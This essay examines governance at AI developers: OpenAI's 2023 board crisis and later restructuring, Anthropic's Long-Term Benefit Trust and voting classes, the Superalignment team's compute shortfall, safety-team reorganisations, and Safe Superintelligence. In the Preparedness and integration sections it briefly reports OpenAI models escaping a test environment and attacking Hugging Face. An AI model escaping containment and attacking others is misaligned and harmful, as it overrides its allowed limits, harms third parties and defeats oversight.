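### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began with the kind of control that DeepMind's founders wanted. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 they added a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them limited returns, but the non-profit's board still controlled the whole organisation. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

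On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft found out only shortly before the public. By Monday it had offered Altman a job and said it would welcome his colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was one of them, although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

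The board kept its legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision, but the directors could not make the staff stay. If 95 per cent of the employees had left, the non-profit would have controlled OpenAI's name and models without the people who knew how to run and improve them. The staff's threat to leave was credible because they could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology.

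Employees also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Many employees were probably also loyal to him. The directors weakened their position by explaining so little, since employees deciding whether to sign the letter knew what they might lose but had no evidence that the board was right.

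Accounts still differ on why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Fortune reports that the reasons were partly about safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures on several occasions. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because a board can't oversee safety through a chief executive whose reports it doesn't trust.

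The crisis is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board held back a dangerous model and explained its reasons. Staff might well accept a delay more readily than the loss of a popular chief executive. But the crisis is strong evidence that employees and one large supplier can reverse a board's decision within days without casting a vote. A board that expects this may also avoid decisions its staff would oppose, and the public would not see that it had done so.

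### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later tried to reduce the non-profit's role. In December 2024 it proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business, leaving the non-profit to pursue charitable projects. It dropped this plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, but the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and took a 26 per cent stake.

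A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general describes much of the OpenAI Foundation's control over the company. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, under which directors balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. The attorney general also oversees charities in California and can take them to court, and so has some power to hold the Foundation to its purpose.

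OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company does well. But the stake also gives the Foundation a reason to dislike delays. In the earlier release example, two more months of testing cost the company $0.6 billion. If the company's value fell by that amount, the Foundation would have about $0.16 billion less to spend on good causes. Its directors don't receive this money themselves, but they may find it hard to give up, especially if they believe in the causes.

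Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals would have. Her main worry was that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors. If the company's board approved a release that some of the Foundation's staff thought reckless, the staff would have to ask many of the same people who approved it to overrule or dismiss themselves.

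There is a case for having some directors sit on both boards, because they know what the company is doing. A separate Foundation board might have to rely on whatever the company's managers chose to report. OpenAI has kept a few directors on only one board, including Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the Foundation's board.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He put it at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and stressed that these numbers expressed his own beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. He did not think the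 industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

The appointment could be a sign that OpenAI wants serious oversight, since it chose a critic who can recognise technical problems and has no vote on the company's commercial plans. It could also improve OpenAI's reputation without changing any decision, because the new director is well respected. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Aprill said that OpenAI does not have to make much public, so probably few outsiders can verify these yet.

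### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors a reason to balance investors' interests against the public's when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. It is a "purpose trust", which means its trustees must pursue a stated aim rather than manage property for particular people, as most trusts do.

The trust gained its power in stages. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in 2023, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven, and the trust has the right to elect four. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions, and it advises the board and management.

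The trust has seats for five trustees. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. There were four when the company listed on the stock market. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust, and the others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Ben Bernanke. Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, used to head the Federal Reserve, the kind of independent institution that some people want AI companies to imitate.

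A trust's membership can change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, as a trustee, but Lichtenberg's October list of trustees did not include him.

None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety research, though Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds may not matter much if their job is to pick capable directors, but they matter more if those directors must judge a technical dispute about whether a model is safe, because the trustees would then need to know whose judgement to rely on.

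*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's stock-market filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees think Anthropic is testing its models too hastily, they can advise the board, and if that fails, they can replace the directors they elected. The new directors could then order more testing or dismiss the chief executive. This is a slow way to influence a launch two weeks away. It is better suited to changing the company's general direction, or to making managers more careful because they know the trust could act.

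### Who elects the directors

On 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public, it described five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
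| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The founders can use the 50.1 per cent on general matters, such as shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but not to fill the trust's four seats. Together, the founders and the trust can therefore elect the whole board, and public investors cannot elect anyone against the founders' wishes.

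Suppose Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons, the share price falls, and every investor except the founders wants new directors. Even if those investors held all the Class A shares and voted together, they would lose all three general seats by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. The founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each, so the actual margin would be wider. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but this would not reduce the 50.1 per cent of the vote.

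If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share follows the Class A vote proportionally. For example, if 70 per cent of Class A votes favour a candidate, 70 per cent of the founders' block goes to that candidate. Ordinary investors would then decide who fills the three general seats, while the trust would still elect the other four directors.

If the founders and the trust disagree, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three if all four seats are full and the four vote together. In early October 2026 one of those seats was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not yet replaced him (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trust had in effect given up its majority by leaving the seat empty, since three of the six remaining directors came from the trust and three from shareholders. The charter then in force let Dario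 Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Zinner adds, citing the final prospectus, that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust may therefore be able to fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority. How much this matters depends on who has to approve and what they can object to.

These arrangements will change as the founders leave. Their special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. Ordinary Class A shareholders would then decide the general votes. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile investor would therefore need several years to replace all the directors that shareholders elect. The trust's special share has no expiry date, so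 Anthropic expects the trust to outlast the founders as the main check on the company.

### Who can remove the trust

A trust that investors can abolish gives little protection from them. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's lawyers described three ways of changing the company's trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees. The lawyers called this third method a failsafe against the trustees, and the majority it required was to grow over time as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

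For years outsiders could not tell how secure this made the trust, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. Four days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. The charter was public, and loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trust. The company needed the trustees' consent and large majorities of several share classes to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished agreement.

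Some reports have put the majority needed to override the trust at 85 per cent. The summary of Anthropic's share structure at the front of the October filing does not give that figure, so it should be treated as unconfirmed. If it were correct and applied to general votes, the founders would start with 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9 of the remaining 49.9, which is about 70 per cent of Class A votes. Investors could not reach 85 per cent, or any threshold above 49.9 per cent, without the founders.

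Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected from outside investors but less so from the people it is supposed to oversee. Founders and employees may care more about safety than a pension fund does, but they also own a lot of stock, have careers at the company, and would probably hear management's side first in a dispute. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and still defeated the board. Anthropic's special employee shares could turn some of that informal power into a legal right.

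### Power without votes

Anthropic's largest business partners have hardly any votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of its stock and Google 13.4 per cent, both in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Google, Microsoft, the chip designers NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, and two other companies bought another $26 billion worth of these shares alongside the public offering. Judged by the voting rules alone, these companies have little influence over Anthropic.

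Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. AMD had agreed to buy shares in Anthropic as the company received and installed AMD's chips. Broadcom offered Anthropic loans to help pay for the equipment Broadcom supplies. Google and AMD have since counted $12.5 billion of the shares they bought at the listing towards the money they had promised, so that part arrived without further conditions.

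Anthropic had to pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. These fixed payments create pressure to launch on time, and a revenue target adds to it. Even directors elected by a trust with no money at stake will feel this pressure, because a company that can't pay its bills can't pursue its mission.

Zinner points out that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company has also become less dependent on its suppliers, since it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. With this money, it can postpone a product more easily than it could as a private company waiting for the next instalment. The listing therefore reduced the influence of some partners without voting rights, although it also exposed Anthropic to public investors, who hold few votes.

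### Are founders and trustees answerable to anyone?

One objection to all these structures is that if investors can't remove the directors, nobody may be able to. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, compares them with the arrangement Unilever accepted when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, which let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states then sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. "Basically these people could do whatever they wanted," Fried told Fortune, adding that they "couldn't easily be removed". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) names the problem after this case.

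Fried's comparison fits the legal position at OpenAI in 2023 but not the outcome. OpenAI's directors made one decision that the staff and Microsoft opposed, and most of them had left the board within a week. Ben & Jerry's board also had less power in practice than Fried's remark suggests. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board's objections and sold the Israeli part of the business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream. Such boards have some power to embarrass or obstruct, but they depend on others to carry out their decisions.

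The complaint has more force against founders, who usually run the company as well as control votes. Anthropic's founders can elect three directors, and two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board. The trust is supposed to check their power. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors chose the later ones. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that this history could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

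Stock-market rules add little protection. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, exempts "controlled companies" from some requirements, including having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The committee also receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee, so Amodei learns early who may soon help oversee her, though the committee has no reported power to reject the choice.

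Defenders of the trust can reply that making directors answerable to investors would defeat its purpose. If investors could remove trustees for supporting a costly delay, the trustees would have the same incentives as an ordinary board. Trustees who are hard to remove also have time to learn the business and more freedom to make unpopular decisions. The Federal Reserve's governors have similar protection.

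This is a good argument against giving investors the power of removal, but it does not show that nobody should have it. Elected politicians appoint each new Federal Reserve governor, whereas Anthropic's trustees reappoint one another each year with no say for outsiders. According to Anthropic's description of the trust, the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce the trust agreement, but members of the public cannot. If the trustees neglect humanity's interests, the people best placed to complain are therefore the managers they oversee and the investors whose pressure the trust is meant to resist.

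Publicity is a partial substitute. Anthropic (2026) has begun to publish an annual *Public Benefit Report*, in which it grades its progress towards its mission and the trust adds a commentary at the end. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But Anthropic chose the goals, collected the evidence and wrote the assessment, and readers who find it unconvincing can only say so.

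OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because California's attorney general is neither an investor nor an employee and can go to court to protect the Foundation's charitable purpose. He would still need to hear about a problem, and he may be reluctant to challenge a large employer in his own state. Anthropic's trustees, however, have no stake like the Foundation's 26 per cent that would give them a financial reason to avoid a delay. A company could combine these protections by giving control to trustees without a financial interest and letting a public official remove them for neglecting their purpose, but not for making an expensive decision. That official would become a new source of political pressure, so the grounds for removal would have to be narrow enough to stop him from punishing the company for refusing a government contract.

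## Separate teams, reserved computing power and companies without products

Directors who want more caution still depend on the staff who test the models. Those staff need colleagues, money and compute, which managers well below the board usually allocate. A company can limit those managers' discretion by promising the safety programme its own team, a fixed budget or chips reserved for its use.

### How a company reserves resources

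Reserving staff is fairly simple. The company approves a number of posts, lets the head of the safety programme fill them, and stops other managers from borrowing those staff. But the company can still shrink the team without ordering a cut, by not replacing people who leave. If a 30-person team loses a tenth of its members each quarter, about 13 remain after two years.

Compute is harder to reserve because teams usually share machines. Each team gets a quota, and scheduling software runs the most urgent jobs first. A large quota doesn't help a safety team much if other teams' jobs always count as more urgent.

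Suppose a safety team has a quota of 1,000 chips and needs all of them for ten days to test a new model. A product manager asks it to use 200 chips for fifty days instead. The team gets the same amount of compute, but the result arrives forty days later, perhaps after the launch. The company could also supply older chips without enough memory to run the new model, or supply the right chips but deny the team access to the model. An accountant who only added up chip-hours would miss all three problems.

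### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would aim to solve the main technical problems in that time.

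The plan depended on compute. Existing methods relied on people to judge a model's answers, so they would stop working once the answers became too difficult to judge. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human and run it on a vast scale. To make sure they could trust it, the staff would use other AI systems to help evaluate it, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

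The team published one of its main results that December. It had used a weak model to train a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than themselves. The strong model did better than the weak one, but worse than it would have with good training data.

By then the team was struggling to get chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI gave it far less than 20 per cent through the ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source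 said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. On their account, the team's compute depended on one man's standing with his colleagues. Another source told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, even Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, could not get the company to deliver the compute it had announced.

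Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then dissolved the team, a little over ten months into its planned four-year project, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the work would move into OpenAI's broader research effort.

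Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about how to make future ones safe. This strategy is defensible, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced the previous summer and does not explain the refused requests. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, so readers cannot check their individual accounts. Leike did say publicly, however, that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

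### What 20 per cent meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Many outsiders assumed OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, including whatever it bought later.

As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its yearly supply then grew tenfold. The table compares the readings.

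| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's whole supply | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's supply | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 360 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise gives alignment research 18 times as much compute as the least generous. The wording "secured to date" rules out the bottom row. OpenAI could keep the promise as worded by spreading 20 units evenly, which would give the team 5 per cent of the supply at the start and 0.5 per cent at the end.

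OpenAI grew faster than in this example. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Five per cent of the 2023 figure is 0.01 gigawatts, about half a per cent of the capacity OpenAI had two years later. The promised amount may have been larger, because "secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

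The vague wording also makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023. But if the promised share was to be spread evenly over four years, OpenAI owed the team only about 4 per cent of that compute in the ten months the team existed. If OpenAI planned to leave most of the share until the end, it has until July 2027. By then the missing compute will be cheap for a company of its size, but it will come too late for the research the team wanted to do in 2023.

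OpenAI later changed its account of what the compute was for. When a group of US senators asked in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge, Altman replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He didn't say how much it had used so far. The original announcement partly allowed for this broader account, because it called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said many teams were expected to contribute. But the pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and the announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If those existing efforts count, a company can meet much of its target with work it was already doing.

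Monitoring AI systems shows how much the definition can matter. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If this applied to all of the company's work, monitoring would take up a sixth of its computing (20 units out of every 120). Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving today, but a company could use that much computing power on it without doing any research into how to align the next model.

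### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

Safety staff kept leaving OpenAI in the months after the Superalignment team closed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the people working on the long-term risks of AI had left and that the rest were "increasingly marginalized". The departures included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company by then, but the named departures support his claim that the group had shrunk.

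In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time and wrote that neither was ready. According to Fortune (2024), the company's new chief economist took over part of the team's work, and Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until February 2026. OpenAI called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. It resembled Superalignment mostly in name, though Gizmodo described it as an apparent successor. Its closure is therefore weak evidence of how much alignment research OpenAI was doing. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

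OpenAI made a larger change that same month. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving, and the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

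In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. The newspaper said this happened at the end of July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for hacking.

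OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company said that the leaders of its work on hacking, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

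This could matter when a danger involves more than one subject. Suppose a model is fairly good at both breaking into computers and planning biology experiments, but stays just below the company's limit for each. Two specialists could each report an acceptable result, and somebody would still need to ask whether the model could break into a laboratory and use its equipment. According to OpenAI, this is Jain's job. How well she can do it depends on how much time and staff she has, which OpenAI's reply did not cover.

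Brockman described the reorganisation as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him alongside a source who told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Sales and operations executives were also leaving.

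None of these reorganisations proves that OpenAI does less safety work than before. The company has grown a great deal, and it may now have more safety staff and give them more compute than it did in 2023. But each time a team closes or moves, outsiders have more trouble judging whether safety work has shrunk, because they can't compare this year's team with last year's.

### A company that sells nothing

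In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), a company with no product department, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, *Superintelligence is within reach*, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It promises to avoid distraction from product cycles and to use a business model that keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

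At SSI no product manager can take chips from the researchers to serve customers or rescue a launch. Sutskever has argued that this also makes the company's money go further. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and much of their research effort on product features, so the gap in what remains for research is smaller than it looks. For example, a company with $30 billion that spends 80 per cent of it on products has $6 billion left for research, only twice as much as a research company with $3 billion.

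But SSI also plans to advance AI capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stays ahead. Its researchers therefore still have to choose between using chips to make a model stronger and using them to test whether it is safe. A rival's progress could push them towards the stronger model even if they have no customers. SSI has not said publicly how it divides its compute or how it would know that safety had fallen behind.

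SSI has raised money easily. Investors put in $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion. In July 2026 the chip designer Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment, which would let SSI increase its compute tenfold within a year. SSI still had no product or revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Neither company disclosed how much Nvidia invested. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever*, put it at $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total to $8 billion, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave the total as $7 billion.

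Investors presumably still want a profit. If they want their shares to gain 25 per cent a year, which is not an unusual target for a risky young company, SSI would have to be worth about $98 billion five years after the $32 billion valuation. It could reach that price for a while on hope alone, but eventually it would have to sell something, or sell itself to a company that does. The website's claim covers only *short-term* pressure and is probably accurate. SSI's investors have given it time, but they may become less patient if the research goes slowly or another company reaches its goal first.

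Nvidia's investment also makes SSI more dependent on one supplier. The agreement gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest computing platform (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Like Anthropic's suppliers, Nvidia could use this dependence to influence SSI even without votes, though no report suggests that it has.

A company without products can also lose people to rivals that have them. In the summer of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to buy SSI. Sutskever refused, but Gross, a founder and the chief executive at the time, left to join Meta's new AI laboratory about a year after agreeing to SSI's plan to work in isolation. Sutskever took over as chief executive and later told Patel that Gross was the only person from SSI to go.

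Sutskever has since become less sure about the isolation. SSI originally called itself a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In the November 2025 interview he still saw value in staying out of day-to-day competition, but he thought the plan might have to change if superintelligence took a long time to build. He also said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. This is close to the argument that companies learn about safety from use. Sutskever had stronger reasons than most to reject that argument, and he now partly accepts it. If SSI starts releasing models, it will have users and probably deadlines.

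SSI may release its first model soon. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Gavin Baker, an investor, said in early August 2026 that SSI planned to release the model that month. The article also says that on 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, wrote that he had just received access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. Casado did not name the model, but a16z is an investor in SSI, and observers guessed that the model was SSI's. SSI had not shown a model to the public when Globes wrote about the company on 26 August.

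Outsiders know very little about SSI's safety work. In its first two years the company published no research, and for much of that time its website had little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants, according to 机器之心. Nvidia reportedly got a rare look inside the company before investing. But an investor mainly wants to know whether the technology works and will be valuable, and once it owns shares it has a reason to speak well of the company. SSI may be doing excellent alignment research, but no one without a financial interest in the company has been in a position to confirm it, which makes SSI well insulated but hardly accountable.

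### Should safety staff work apart from everyone else?

Many people in the field think a separate safety team is a mistake even when the company funds it adequately. After the Superalignment team closed, several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating it from OpenAI's other researchers may have been a problem all along, in part because this can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Engineers who meet safety staff only when a launch is in doubt will tend to see them as an obstacle.

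Separation can also leave the safety staff badly informed. The people training a model are usually the first to notice when it does something odd, and they are more likely to mention it to a colleague nearby than to another department. Companies make decisions about training data and rewards months before a launch, when a problem may still be easy to fix, so a safety team that doesn't see the model until it is finished is too late to influence them. Having a safety department may also lead everyone else to conclude that safety isn't their responsibility.

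Some alignment methods become useful only when product engineers adopt them, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers who never work with product teams might invent a method that is too slow or expensive for anyone to use.

The usual reply is that work shared among all teams is the first to be cut when time is short. Suppose ten product teams of ten engineers each promise to spend a tenth of their time on safety, which adds up to the work of ten people. In a busy quarter, each manager makes the small and reasonable decision to halve the team's safety time. The company loses the work of five people, though nobody decided to halve the safety programme. If ten people had instead formed a separate safety team, one executive would have had to order the transfer of five of them, and others could have objected.

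Shared work also gives each engineer one task that is easy to measure and another that is hard to measure, a combination Holmstrom and Milgrom advised against. The leader of an integrated team must settle its disputes with the researchers privately. Glaese is responsible for both safety tests and training runs, so when she has to choose between them, the board may never learn of the choice.

OpenAI's record does not settle whether safety teams should be separate or integrated. The Superalignment team had its own name, leaders and purpose, but it had to ask the company's ordinary managers for compute every quarter. Its separation reduced its influence without securing its compute, so its failure is weak evidence against a separate team with a secure budget. There is also some evidence for integration. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026, only weeks after it put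 safety under a research leader, so the new structure did not stop it from acting on a warning. But its models had just attacked another company, and it might have paused under any structure.

The case for integration is mostly about information and daily contact, while the case for separation is mostly about money and authority. A company can therefore seat safety researchers beside the engineers and give them the same meetings and access to models, while somebody outside the product and research departments sets their budget and decides their promotions. NASA tried something similar when its headquarters, rather than the shuttle programme, paid for its engineering authority. The arrangement costs more and leads to some arguments over who is in charge. It would suit long-term alignment research and the testing of dangerous abilities better than routine work such as teaching a chatbot to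 refuse harmful requests, which product engineers have to do anyway.

### Writing a reservation that lasts

A company that promises a percentage of its compute to safety research should state what total the percentage applies to. That total should be all the compute the company uses each quarter, on its own machines and on rented ones, because a share of what it holds on one date becomes a smaller part of the total as the company grows. The company should adjust for chip speed, so that it can't meet the target with old chips, and list which work counts. The promise should exclude product monitoring and the tests needed for a launch, since these are part of the cost of selling AI.

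A company can reserve more computing power than its safety staff can use. If OpenAI had given a fifth of its 2025 capacity to a team of 25 people, they would probably have wasted much of it. The reservation should therefore grow with the number of staff who can use it, and the safety programme should be able to lend spare chips to other teams, provided it gets them back within a day or two. Lending would also address the complaint that reserved chips sit idle while customers wait.

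A promise of computing power should last at least as long as the research it supports. If it sets only a four-year total, the company can postpone nearly all of the computing power, so the promise also needs a minimum for each quarter. As the end approaches, staff start to worry about what comes next and look for other jobs. One solution is to let the promise run indefinitely and require two years' notice of any cut. Researchers could then begin an eighteen-month project knowing they would have the chips to finish it.

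An executive who wants a safety team's reserved compute for something else should not be able to change the terms of the reservation. That power could go to the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI and to the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Both groups should have to explain any change in writing. Managers could still borrow reserved compute in an emergency, such as a serious security flaw in a product, if they returned the same amount the following quarter. The committee or directors should also be able to cut the budget of a team that does poor work. They would need occasional reviews by outside researchers to judge the work, since neither the team nor the managers who compete with it for chips can be neutral.

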